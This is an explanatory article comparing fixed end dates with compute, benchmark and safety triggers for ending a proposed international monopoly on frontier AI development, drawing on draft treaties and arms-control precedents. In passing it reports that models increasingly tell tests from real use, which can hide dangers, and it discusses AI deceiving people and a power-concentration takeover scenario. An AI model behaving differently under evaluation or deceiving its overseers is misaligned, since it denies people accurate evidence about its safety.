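# Calendar dates or capability milestones for ending an exclusive right to develop frontier AI

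## What an exclusive right to develop frontier AI is, and how it can end

An exclusive right to develop frontier AI is a proposed arrangement in which several states set up one organisation to build the most capable general-purpose AI systems and forbid everyone else to build them. No such right exists, but researchers have drafted versions of it since 2023, mostly out of fear that companies and countries racing one another will build systems that nobody can control. The drafts give some detail on membership, security and how much computing power outsiders may use, but little on how the arrangement would end. As Finke (2026) notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, early work concentrated on the restrictions and gave little attention to how they would end, though governments would want to know this before signing.

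The term of an exclusive right is how long it lasts. A calendar-dated term ends on a day fixed in advance. An indexed term ends when a measured quantity reaches a set level. That quantity could be the computing power that goes into AI systems, what those systems can do, or how well their makers can show that the systems are safe.

### How developers build and measure frontier AI

A modern AI model is a very large network of simple processing units. Developers train it on huge collections of text, images and other data. When the model makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts its weights, which are the strengths of the connections between units. Anyone who copies the finished weights has, in effect, copied the model. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, more than 100 independent experts put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

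Part of that money buys compute, the processing power used in training. Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. The largest runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) in 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, Inside Privacy's summary of the same report. A compute threshold is a legal limit or trigger set at some number of FLOP. Compute is easier to police than ideas because governments can count chips and inspect data centres. But compute is only an indirect measure of what a model can do, and the same amount produces more capability each year.

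The usual way to measure capability directly is a benchmark, a standard set of questions or tasks with a score. Scores often overstate how useful a system will be in real work. They can also fail to reveal dangers, because models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work people do. Superintelligence is AI that is much better than people at all of that work. Alignment is the problem of getting such systems to pursue the goals their makers intend, and there is no generally accepted solution for systems smarter than the people checking them.

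### Two proposals for a single developer

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) makes the starker of the two proposals, in which a consortium would run the world's only advanced AI facility. Signatory states would ban all other training runs above 10^24 FLOP, about a hundredth of the size of the largest runs of 2025. They would order cloud-computing companies to block such runs, and would later control the supply of chips as well. Narrow systems, such as those for medical imaging or fraud detection, could continue as before.

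Inside the facility, researchers would start with models at about the level of GPT-4, the OpenAI system released in 2023, and try to match existing abilities in a form they could prove safe. They would attempt anything stronger only after that succeeded. If the proof failed, they would stop building and wait for a breakthrough. The governance plan is an outline. It proposes a treaty open to all countries, perhaps championed at first by the United States and China. Membership in the ban would be broad, a much smaller group would be admitted to the research, and every signatory would receive benefits. Hausenloy and colleagues set aside whether governments would ever agree to it.

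They also give no end date for the consortium, its monopoly or the ban. A companion draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), sets no fixed term either, but it requires the parties to review the limit at least once a year and lets any state leave on six months' notice. Under Article VI, a future international agency may lift the limit if it gets compelling evidence that it can itself build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence safely, though "lift" could mean raise or abolish. Article II also bans AGI and superintelligence at any level of compute, and the treaty has no provision for ending this ban.

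William MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI" is the more detailed scheme and requires less of outsiders. MacAskill, a philosopher, set it out in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, and warned that it is closer to work in progress than to a finished proposal. He took the model from Intelsat, the international body that built the first global communications satellite network. The project would have nine founding members: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the supply of chips. Other countries, including China, could join later. The project would hire one or more existing AI companies to do the work, and would fund training runs considerably larger than would otherwise happen.

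Votes would follow equity, with the United States holding 52 percent, the other founders 15 percent between them, and countries that keep to the rules 10 percent. Later investors could buy the remaining 23 percent, but companies among them would get no vote. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major ones, such as which values to train into the system and when to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of at least six of the nine founders. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explains that this arrangement lets allies secure most of the benefits of a joint project through real influence over a few decisions, and that the United States is more likely to accept a plan that leaves it in charge day to day. As a check on an American takeover, the leaders of every founding member would have access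 to kill switches in the data centres.

Members could train a model above 10^27 FLOP, ten times the 2025 mark, only with the project's approval and under inspection, to ensure it does not learn to automate AI research. Non-members that respect the same limit would share in the profits and could buy access to some of the project's models. Those that exceed it without permission would lose all AI-related trade.

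MacAskill wants "at least a short-term monopoly" on AGI, so that the project can slow down when it needs to, even for a few months at a time. He does not say how long the monopoly should last. His draft treaty is explicitly interim and calls for definitive arrangements some years after AGI or by a backstop date, but he does not say that the monopoly or the compute limit would lapse at that point. The interim clause rests on an argument that MacAskill and Rose Hadshar make in Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026): nobody yet knows how to design good government for a world with AGI, and people will do it better later, with AI's help. The parties would therefore renegotiate who governs the project, and the new terms could keep the monopoly, end it or not mention it.

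The project may change the 10^27 limit as it learns more, but the draft oddly leaves this power off its list of major decisions. Read literally, the draft would allow the United States to unilaterally tighten or loosen the limit on everyone else, while a formal amendment of the treaty would need a supermajority.

### The project, the monopoly and the limits on outsiders

Part of the vagueness comes from bundling. The project, its exclusivity and the limits on outsiders need not begin together or end together.

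A joint project does not need a monopoly. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that mid-sized AI powers pool chips, researchers and data to compete with American and Chinese developers, without barring anyone from development. Restrictions can also exist without a joint project. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025) proposes restricting frontier development first, and lists the creation of a globally monitored project among the possible conditions for relaxing the restrictions. Finke takes up that idea and assumes that everyone outside the new project would stay restricted after it opened.

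So it matters which piece a term applies to. If states close the project but keep the limits, the result is a moratorium on everyone. If they drop the limits and keep the project, it becomes one competitor among several, probably with a long head start. They could also license a second developer, which would end the exclusivity but keep the limits on everyone else. The right can also end gradually. Finke distinguishes relaxing an agreement from terminating it, and describes a compute limit that rises in steps until it no longer restrains anyone.

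Intelsat lost its near-monopoly in stages, as MacAskill and Hadshar recount in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). The interim agreements of 1964 gave the United States about 60 percent of the votes and ruled out separate regional systems. The definitive agreements that replaced them in 1973 capped the American share at 40 percent and included a procedure for setting up separate systems. Domestic competitors appeared in the 1970s and regional ones in the 1980s. The organisation continued for many years after losing its near-monopoly and became a private company only in 2001.

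The right can also be limited in scope. In a companion note on differential AI development, Forethought would limit the monopoly to training runs that are above a compute threshold and also aim at dangerous abilities, chiefly the automation of AI research and chip design. Companies could still train very large models for other purposes, such as forecasting. If it lasts too long, a narrow monopoly does less damage than a broad one. However, inspectors must judge what a training run is for, which is harder than counting operations.

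### Early expiry and overrun

An exclusive right can end before open development is safe (early expiry) or continue after open development has become safe (overrun).

If the exclusive right expires too early, everyone is put at risk. Developers go back to racing, with systems that they may not be able to control or that others may misuse. The people exposed include citizens of countries that never joined the project and had no vote on when it ended. Finke likewise assumes that the risks of AI in general threaten all of humanity, not only the states developing it. Early expiry may also be hard to undo. States can in principle reimpose a ban, but nobody can recall a model's weights once a developer has published them.

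If an exclusive right lasts too long, the excluded companies lose business, and the public loses the cures, products and growth that a wider field of developers would have produced. Both proposals reduce these losses by sharing benefits. The consortium would share them with its signatories, and MacAskill's project would also share them with well-behaved non-members. But a country that receives a share still has little or no say over the technology, which is a more serious problem. In *AGI and World Government*, MacAskill and Hadshar reason that whoever governs the first project to build AGI also decides what its AI systems obey. If those systems then quickly improve themselves into superintelligence, the project could automate most of the economy, raise an army and stop anyone else from catching up. It would then be a world government in practice, and it would decide for itself whether to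 give power back.

On that account, a long overrun could be as irreversible as early expiry, since the states entitled to end the right might no longer be able to enforce its end. The argument depends heavily on how fast and how concentrated AI progress is, which MacAskill and Hadshar admit nobody knows. If progress is slow, or rivals stay close behind, an overrun is mostly an economic loss, and governments can end the right late without disaster.

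The people with the best information about which error is nearer will often have a stake in the answer. Finke expects companies that want to build frontier AI to work hard to satisfy any exit condition, whatever its purpose, and warns that other actors may spend resources on keeping the restrictions after they stop being useful. An exclusive project that pays profits to its members is an obvious candidate to try to keep them.

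The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar problem for AI policy in general, the "evidence dilemma." Governments that act early may impose useless or harmful rules, while those that wait for proof may leave people unprotected. Under an exclusive right, however, the restrictions are already in force, so waiting for better evidence prolongs the monopoly.

### Capability milestones and safety conditions

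A capability milestone is a stated level of what AI can do. A safety condition is a requirement that someone show a working solution to stated problems, such as alignment. When an AI system first automates AI research, it reaches a capability milestone, and a danger may have arrived, but this doesn't show that anyone has dealt with the danger. Milestones and safety conditions are easy to confuse when drafting a term because both can look like markers of progress.

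A capability milestone alone is an awkward trigger for ending a monopoly. Forethought singles out automated AI research as the most worrying ability because it could quickly take the world from systems that people can easily control to ones they perhaps cannot. A right that expired when AGI arrived would let anyone develop frontier AI at about the time its founders had feared most. The milestone would be better used, for example, to start a countdown or to require the parties to meet.

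Miotti (2023), in *Taking control*, makes the same distinction in a dispute over company policy. Several AI companies had begun testing their models for dangerous abilities and promising precautions if they found any. Miotti objects that this treats a system as safe until someone shows otherwise. The tests cover only the dangers they look for, and no one has a complete list. He would require developers to provide affirmative evidence of safety before they proceed. For instance, they might show how a system reaches its conclusions, that it cannot deceive people on its own initiative, or that defeating its safeguards would cost an attacker more than $100,000. He concedes that experts did not know how to show affirmative safety. If nobody can produce the proof that a safety condition requires, an exclusive right that depends on that condition may never end.

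A safety condition also has to specify who must be able to develop AI safely. In the treaty that Miotti drafted, the test is whether the international agency can build superintelligence safely. The agency might pass that test in a sealed facility with the world's best researchers, and governments would still know little about what would happen if a hurried start-up tried the same thing with rented chips. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions that come closer to what ending an exclusive right requires. They ask for a years-long record of solving alignment problems and an expert consensus that the methods work, but also for strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous systems, which concern the world outside the project.

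## The case for a fixed date

The simplest way to end an exclusive right is to write a date into the treaty that creates it. The right lapses on that date unless the parties agree to extend it, and no one has to establish what AI can do or whether it is safe.

Everyone can tell whether a date has passed, including governments excluded from the project. This matters more for a monopoly than for most arrangements, because the project would hold nearly all the evidence about the most advanced systems. If its right ended when its models reached some level of ability, outsiders would depend on the project to report that the models had reached it. Finke warns that even when a condition is clearly worded, it may be hard to produce evidence that all the signatories trust.

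A date is also hard to manipulate. A company can train a model to do well or badly on a particular test. Finke considers the idea of relaxing restrictions after a period without AI incidents, and points out that anyone who wanted to keep the restrictions could cause incidents on purpose. Moving a date would require persuading the parties to change the treaty, which other governments would notice.

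A fixed date also means that the members who profit from the exclusive right must win support to extend it, rather than its opponents having to win support to end it. This limits how long a monopoly can entrench itself, but only if the date arrives while other states can still enforce it. On MacAskill and Hadshar's account, they may not keep that ability for long after AGI, so this argument favours short terms.

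Governments could also agree on a date now, before anyone knows how to write a good safety test. Finke suggests that a fixed time limit, ending in a conference that votes on an extension, could be a stopgap while better conditions are worked out. He rates fixed limits high on verifiability and precedent but low on accuracy.

### The dates in current proposals

One well-known plan for slowing AI includes a figure of 20 years and another includes the year 2040, but neither figure is an expiry date.

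*A Narrow Path* (2024) comes from ControlAI, a non-profit that Miotti founded and directs. Its first phase consists of laws and institutions meant to stop everyone from building superintelligence for at least 20 years. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, Miotti called the number a "forcing function." Once planners have a figure, they can ask whether the proposed measures would hold for that long, which is a stricter test than asking whether each one would help a bit.

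Miotti settled on 20 years because governments are slow, new institutions and a science of intelligence take time to build, and people tend to underestimate how long big projects take. He thinks a very fast effort could finish sooner, though he knows people who consider 20 years too short. He agreed with the interviewer's suggestion that the real rule is to wait until the problems are solved, and that the 20 years give people something to unite around.

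The 20 years are therefore a design target and a minimum. Even the last phase of Miotti's plan aims at powerful AI that people use as a tool. He explicitly excludes superintelligence, so he is not suggesting that anyone may build it in year 21.

The other date comes from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 and subtitled "Plan A". *AI 2040* describes itself as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had not intervened. According to the commentator Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, AI dominates the American election of 2028 and the new administration acts in 2029. The two countries temporarily halt new training, then resume in the early 2030s under a shared ceiling on capability, which they raise together. Around 2035, according to a review titled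 *Plan A by AI 2040*, they stop almost all further increases in capability, when AI matches top human experts at nearly every task. They then use these systems to work on alignment. In about 2040 they give AI the final say over matters such as the use of nuclear weapons, and superintelligence follows soon after.

None of these years is a legal deadline, and 2040 is the project's guess at when a safety condition would be met. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the text, says in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that superintelligence comes so soon after the handover "just for narrative flow." If the AI systems reported that they needed until 2100 to be sure of its safety, he would give them until 2100. He also puts the pause at about ten years, which does not fit between the mid-2030s and 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, says in an interview summarised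 by Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that the pause may continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. According to *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, the project's roadmap also has a pause that starts at a capability threshold and ends at the handover, though it was written for a different plan with less time to spare.

Richard Ngo, who criticised drafts of the plan, foresaw the misunderstanding and advised the authors to remove all the dates. Zvi disagrees, arguing that a story like this needs them and that critics would have mocked their absence.

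There are reasons for the rough length of the delay, which Thomas Larsen, one of the authors, put at "maybe a decade or so" in Axios' *First look*. Some set an upper limit. A long halt might collapse, and Astral Codex Ten mentions that inspectors would probably miss 1.5 percent of chips, which a cheating government could use to reach dangerous AI after somewhat more than ten years. Later still, better chips and algorithms would let small laboratories train dangerous systems without inspectors noticing. Other reasons set a lower limit. Kokotajlo thinks that a few months are far too short for alignment, and that human researchers alone would probably need more than a decade. With help from a billion trustworthy AI researchers, he finds a few years plausible.

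The reasons for an upper limit also apply to an exclusive right, since outsiders would be just as able to hide chips from a single project. But Kokotajlo's plan itself does not, because he considers a monopoly on AI terrible and wants other companies and countries to catch up with the leaders. A treaty that gave one project sole rights until 2040 would use his date for something he opposes.

Finke recommends a legal term in the strict sense. An agreement to limit AI would end after five years, with a possible extension of two more if the parties have not agreed on conditions for relaxing it. He gives no reason for choosing five years, though he derives another of his numbers, four months' notice for withdrawal, from how fast companies can build data centres.

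### How dated arms treaties ended

Rival states have put end dates on arms treaties for a century. The Washington Naval Treaty limited the warships of the main naval powers after the First World War. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. START and New START limited the long-range nuclear forces of the United States and Russia.

| Treaty | Original term | Rule for continuing | What happened |
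|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | About 14 years, to the end of 1936 | Continues until two years after any party gives notice | Japan gave notice in 1934, and the treaty ended on the first possible date |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 25 years from 1970 | A conference chooses between an indefinite extension and a fixed one | The parties made it permanent in 1995 |
| START (1991) | 15 years | Five-year extensions by agreement | Expired in December 2009, before its replacement was ready |
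| New START (2010) | 10 years | One extension of up to five years | The parties extended it in 2021, Russia suspended it in 2023, and it expired in February 2026 |

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the closest of the four to an exclusive right. It accepts five states as nuclear powers and forbids all its other members to acquire the weapons. The deadline did force a decision in 1995, but the conference chose to make this unequal arrangement permanent. The treaty's wording made this more likely, because it did not give the conference the option of letting the treaty lapse. Many of the states without weapons also had reason to agree, because they did not want their neighbours to build bombs. Even so, the treaty is an awkward precedent for anyone who favours a fixed date as a way to limit entrenchment.

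New START had a much stricter rule. The presidents could extend it only once, though they needed no vote in the US Senate to do so, as the Carnegie Endowment noted before the extension. The lack of a vote made the 2021 renewal easy, but that renewal used up the only extension. The Arms Control Association's *Life After New START* describes later ideas for keeping the treaty alive as ranging "from impossible to implausible," and contrasts New START with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose drafters provided for extension from the start. A successor to New START would have needed the Senate's consent, which Johnson (2025), in *Sealing Pandora's Box*, thought unlikely.

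In September 2025 Vladimir Putin proposed that Russia and the United States informally keep to New START's main limits for another year. Asked about the treaty the following January, Donald Trump said, "If it expires, it expires," as quoted by the Quincy Institute. He declined the offer and said he wanted a wider agreement that included China, according to the Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START*. The treaty ended on 5 February 2026, and Chatham House reported afterwards that talks on a successor had not begun. A deadline can force governments to choose, but they may choose to let an agreement lapse without replacing it.

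The date also did not guarantee that the treaty would work until it expired. Russia had suspended its participation three years earlier, and the Atlantic Council (2026) calls what remained a "hollow shell." But it would be unfair to blame the date, since the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 had no end date and the United States still withdrew from it in 2002.

The end of the original START is more worrying in one respect, because both governments wanted a replacement and still missed the deadline. START expired in December 2009, according to International Intrigue's *The last US-Russia nuke pact dies*. The presidents signed New START four months later, and it took effect in February 2011, according to Lawfare's dates. On-site inspections could not resume until then. The 14-month gap did little harm because both countries take years to build a new missile, but an AI developer could train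 a model and publish its weights in that time.

The Washington treaty avoided such a gap, since it continued by default and any party that wanted to leave had to give two years' notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934. But its naval architects began designing the battleship *Yamato*, nearly twice as large as the treaty allowed, while the limits were still in force. A shipyard at Kure started building it in November 1937, ten months after the limits expired.

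### Preparation and lobbying

One of Finke's objections to fixed limits concerns the same kind of behaviour. AI developers who are confident that an agreement will lapse can prepare beforehand for a burst of development. The parties might then have to restrict those preparations too, which would make the agreement harder to enforce.

An AI company could prepare for the end of a limit on the size of training runs without breaking it. It could buy chips to serve its customers, then switch them to training on the day the limit ended. Meanwhile it could collect data, sign contracts for electricity and try out ideas in small runs. A known date makes all this cheaper. Chips lose value quickly as better ones appear, so hoarding them for an uncertain date is expensive, but a company that knows the date can time its deliveries.

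Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that if a deal like Plan A broke down, developers might resume the race with ten or even a hundred times as much compute as they would otherwise have had. If they could use all of it efficiently, a training run that once took a year would take about five weeks with ten times the compute, or four days with a hundred times. Tom Davidson, a critic of the plan, fears that the accumulated chips could cause a sudden explosion in AI capability where there would otherwise have been none. The review *Plan A by AI 2040* argues in reply that knowledge of alignment would also have grown in the meantime, so a later and faster race is not clearly more dangerous. For an exclusive right, that argument holds only if the project shares what it has learned about safety with the newcomers.

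One remedy is to limit stockpiles as well as training. Under Plan A, inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to monitored data centres, and the governments would cap the growth of production. But according to the same review, the cap would let production quadruple every year, so output would be about a thousand times larger after five years. A treaty meant to limit stockpiling would need a much lower cap.

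Kokotajlo relies on a harsher safeguard. If the deal collapsed, the parties would destroy all data centres built since it began, so that the race would resume roughly where it had stopped. This might work if the deal broke down, but probably not if it expired as planned. An expiry date is meant to let others develop frontier AI, and a government is unlikely to demolish its data centres on the day it gains the right to use them for that.

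A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement proposed going further and dismantling the chip factories and the machines that equip them, so that a restart would take 10 to 20 years. One of the authors replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that a hidden stock of 100,000 chips would then give a cheater a greater advantage. If a project with an exclusive right kept its own chips, dismantling the factories would also extend its monopoly for 10 to 20 years after the right had legally ended.

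Finke also objects that the end of a fixed term gives every interested party an occasion to lobby governments over renewal. Whether the lobbying succeeded would depend largely on the voting rule. In MacAskill's project, the United States could extend the monopoly by itself unless the drafters listed renewal among the major decisions. They could require a large majority, or allow only one extension, as in New START.

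Reducing lobbying over the date tends to make it easier to prepare for expiry, and discouraging preparation tends to increase lobbying. If nobody can move the date, there is little to lobby for, but developers can prepare with confidence. If a vote can move it, a company that buys chips for the day after expiry risks a delay, so it has a strong reason to spend money on influencing the vote. An extension can also give parties more time to prepare. *New START ends. But a one-year extension could bring many benefits* (*Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, 2026) argued for another year of limits partly because the United States could use it to work out what forces it needed against China, including extra warheads.

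A stepped release reduces the problem. Suppose outsiders may not train models above 10^27 FLOP, the limit in MacAskill's draft. The treaty could raise this limit tenfold on a fixed day in each of the last three years and abolish it at the end of the third. There would then be less reason to prepare or lobby for any single day, and a company with a huge stock of chips could not immediately use all of it on one model. Governments would also see what developers did at each level before the next step, although they would need the power to stop the timetable if they disliked the result. The steps would also have to be smaller than compute alone would suggest, since the same amount of compute produces more capable models each year.

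## The case for tying the term to compute or capability

A fixed end date commits governments to a guess about how fast AI will improve. If the term is instead tied to a measure of compute or capability, the exclusive right ends sooner when progress is fast and later when it is slow. Governments that disagree about the pace of progress could therefore sign the same agreement.

The pace of AI progress has already changed once with little warning. The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Since then the top score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason in this way, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). A rise of 30 points would take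 five years at the slower pace and just over two at the faster. If negotiators in mid-2024 had set an end date to match an expected level of capability, it would probably have been much too late.

Indexing the term to compute or capability moves the risk of a bad forecast onto the excluded countries. A government that thinks AGI is 30 years away would read "until AGI" as a 30-year monopoly. The project would also have some control over how long its exclusive right lasted, because it would do all the frontier training. Slowing down, as MacAskill wants it to be able to do, would extend the right. Founders may want this so that a pause for safety does not use up the term, but it also rewards needless delay.

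### Counting compute

The right could end when the largest training run reaches a stated amount of compute, or it could cover only runs above a stated amount, like the 10^27 FLOP limit in MacAskill's draft. In the second case, the right's real extent depends on what outsiders can do with runs below the limit. Both designs require someone to measure the compute used in training.

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission, describe two methods. One multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the length of the run, and the share of top speed that the chips actually achieve, which is usually 20 to 60 percent. The other starts from the model's design. Training takes about six operations for each parameter (roughly, each weight) and each token (a word or piece of a word in the training data). Two of these run the token through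 the model and four work out how to correct the weights. So the total is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens.

Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A more detailed calculation gives a figure only about 6 percent higher. Meta used 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each capable of about 10^15 operations a second. At 40 percent of top speed, they would need about 67 days for that much computation. An inspector who knows the chips and the dates can therefore check a developer's figure without seeing the model. Even when outsiders have to guess some of the inputs, estimates based on parameters and tokens usually agree with those based on chips and time to within a factor of two.

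Large runs are also hard to hide. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* relies on the conspicuous footprint and power supply of data centres with more than 100,000 H100s. Intelligence services could probably find centres a tenth of that size, though clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be very difficult to find. At 40 percent of top speed, 100,000 H100s would take more than nine months to complete a 10^27 FLOP run, and a hidden cluster of 10,000 would take about eight years. The largest known data centre, which Epoch AI rates at 1.5 million H100s, could do it in 19 days.

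Another advantage of compute is that developers know the total before they start training. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but they settle for limiting compute because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

The rules for counting compute are still open to dispute. If a developer merges ten models that each took 10^25 FLOP to train, the result could count as 10^26 or as 10^25. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest of the ten, and concede that developers might exploit this. They would also exclude the compute used to generate synthetic training data, although the EU's AI Act includes it.

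### How far a compute threshold drifts

Developers keep finding better algorithms and better data, so a given level of ability takes less compute every year. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, it falls by a factor of 243 in five years. A 10^27 FLOP run would then do what a run of about 2.4 × 10^29 FLOP could have done at the start. To hold outsiders to the original level of ability, the treaty would have to cut a 10^27 FLOP limit to about 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

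The result is very sensitive to the rate:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Fall over five years | What a 10^27 FLOP run is then worth | Limit that holds ability constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 32-fold | 3.2 × 10^28 | 3.1 × 10^25 |
| 3-fold | 243-fold | 2.4 × 10^29 | 4.1 × 10^24 |
| 10-fold | 100,000-fold | 10^32 | 10^22 |
| 60-fold | 780 million-fold | 7.8 × 10^35 | 1.3 × 10^18 |

A limit of 4 × 10^24 FLOP is about the amount of compute used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025. At the tenfold rate, the limit would fall to a level that 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, can reach in about a week. At the sixtyfold rate, a single H100 could reach the limit within an hour, and no government could enforce a limit that low.

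Published estimates cover nearly all of this range. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites figures from 3 to 60 times a year. The most recent estimate, in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026), is at the low end. It pools four measurements, three of which fall between 2.5 and 3.2 times a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three separate sources that put the rate at about three or four times a year. But in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, who co-wrote some of the best-known studies, now guesses about 10 times a year, with an 80 percent chance that the truth is between 2 and 50. He adds that his guess might change from day to day.

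The highest figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and Barnett work. It tracks the least training compute any model has needed so far to reach each level of ability and fits a line through the results, using judgment to give some levels more weight than others. Catch-up progress is the relevant measure for an exclusive right, since outsiders would be repeating what the project had already done. However, such lines often rest on a handful of models, and Ho mentions one that implied a 30,000-fold improvement in a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used a similar method and found rates from 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10-fold, but describes the method as quite unreliable. A drafter could reasonably plan for a rate between 3-fold and 10-fold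 a year, though after five years the two ends of that range differ by a factor of about 400.

All of these rates come from a world without an exclusive project. Outsiders might improve more slowly if there were one, because many of the best researchers would work inside it and it need not publish their methods. Some improvements also help large runs much more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) contrasts an earlier estimate of a 22,000-fold gain over ten years with a gain of perhaps 20-fold for very small runs of about 10^16 FLOP. If that pattern holds at larger sizes, developers below a low limit would gain less than the table suggests. The experiments were tiny, though, and applying their results to modern models means extrapolating across five orders of magnitude.

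On the other hand, outsiders could use the project's models to train their own. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one. Ho cites an early case in which the small model kept 97 percent of the large one's ability using 3 percent of the compute. MacAskill's project would sell access to some of its models, so buyers could try this.

Drift also delays a trigger. Suppose the founders want the right to end when models reach the ability that a 10^29 FLOP run would produce with present methods, so they write 10^29 into the treaty. If the largest run starts at 10^27 and grows fivefold a year, as it has on average since 2020, it reaches that figure after two years and ten months. But if methods also improve threefold a year, models reach the intended ability after 20 months, and the right ends 14 months late. If methods improve tenfold a year, it ends about 20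 months late.

Someone must therefore keep adjusting the number, and the EU's experience is discouraging. Its AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities", and the European Commission's *Article 51* page sets out a duty to amend the figure when technology requires it. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that, as of April 2026, experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one. Whether to raise or lower the threshold is also open to dispute. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, but Erben and colleagues recommend raising it to 10^26 because regulators can examine only so many models. That would not help for long, because Epoch AI expects about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

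Scher and colleagues would let the head of a technical body change the limits immediately if delay would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the governing council agreed. This is fast enough, but under an exclusive right every reduction in the limits would also widen a monopoly. A formula would remove the discretion. Erben and colleagues discuss setting the EU's threshold at a tenth of the largest known training run. At the growth rates used above, applying such a rule to an exclusive project would keep outsiders about ten months behind. They would be much freer than under a fixed limit, but the arrangement would never end and would give the project a permanent head start.

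### Compute spent after training

Developers can also improve a model after its main training run by training it further on hard problems or letting it compute for longer before it answers. Ho cites one estimate that early reasoning models did as well on some science and mathematics benchmarks as older models with roughly ten times the training compute.

The link between the size of the largest training run and ability has already loosened. In September 2025, the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* listed the training run for Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest known, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A summary on Epoch AI's website in July 2026 still named the same model. Over roughly that period, the top score on Epoch's capability index rose from 150 to 162. On the public record, an exclusive right due to end with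 the first 10^27 FLOP run would have come no closer to ending. Companies may have made larger runs in secret, but Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* offers a simpler explanation, that they ran short of chips and found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. It predicts that growth will resume.

The compute used for further training is easy enough to count. Scher and colleagues set a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of models that already exist when their treaty begins. The compute a model uses to answer questions is harder to include, because it changes no weights and grows with the number of customers. Barnett thinks governments may have to monitor it if longer thinking makes models dangerous. He points out that if thinking for that long takes a great deal of compute, only large data centres that are already monitored could do it.

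### Benchmarks and the length of tasks

A term tied to test results would avoid the drift, because a score measures what a model does and not what went into it. But tests become less useful as models improve. FrontierMath was built to last, and mathematicians wrote the problems in Tier 4, its hardest tier, to be as hard as research. When Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of them. Fourteen months later, in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version, as the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that its scores no longer distinguished the best models.

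A saturated benchmark shows that AI can do the kind of problem in the benchmark, and the treaty would need separate evidence for any other abilities the drafters had assumed would come with it. A negotiator in July 2025 might well have taken 90 percent on Tier 4 as a sign of AGI. The score did reflect real ability, and AI systems also settled famous open problems in mathematics during 2026, but the score was much weaker evidence of ability in other work. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that GPT-6 Astra set a record on mathematics benchmarks but trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on software engineering. Mathematics suits AI training unusually well because a computer can check many of the answers.

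Combining many benchmarks into one index helps, since new benchmarks can replace those that stop being useful, but the index would have to be stable enough for a treaty. Globaia, which charts Epoch's index, says Epoch recalculates the whole scale as it adds models and tests, so old scores can move by a few points. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, a three-point shift would move a trigger by about two and a half months, which is tolerable. Globaia dropped an earlier index when a new version rescored only the latest models, so that scores could no longer be compared over time. Because only the distance between two models has meaning on Epoch's scale, a treaty should define its trigger as a distance, such as 30 points above GPT-5. GPT-6 Astra was 16 points above GPT-5 in September 2026, so at the same pace the trigger would come about a year later.

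Drafters would also have to specify whose benchmark scores count. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), which collects results from 2018 to 2026, has to distinguish companies' own figures from independent ones on the same benchmark. Another problem is that developers might tune their models to the test.

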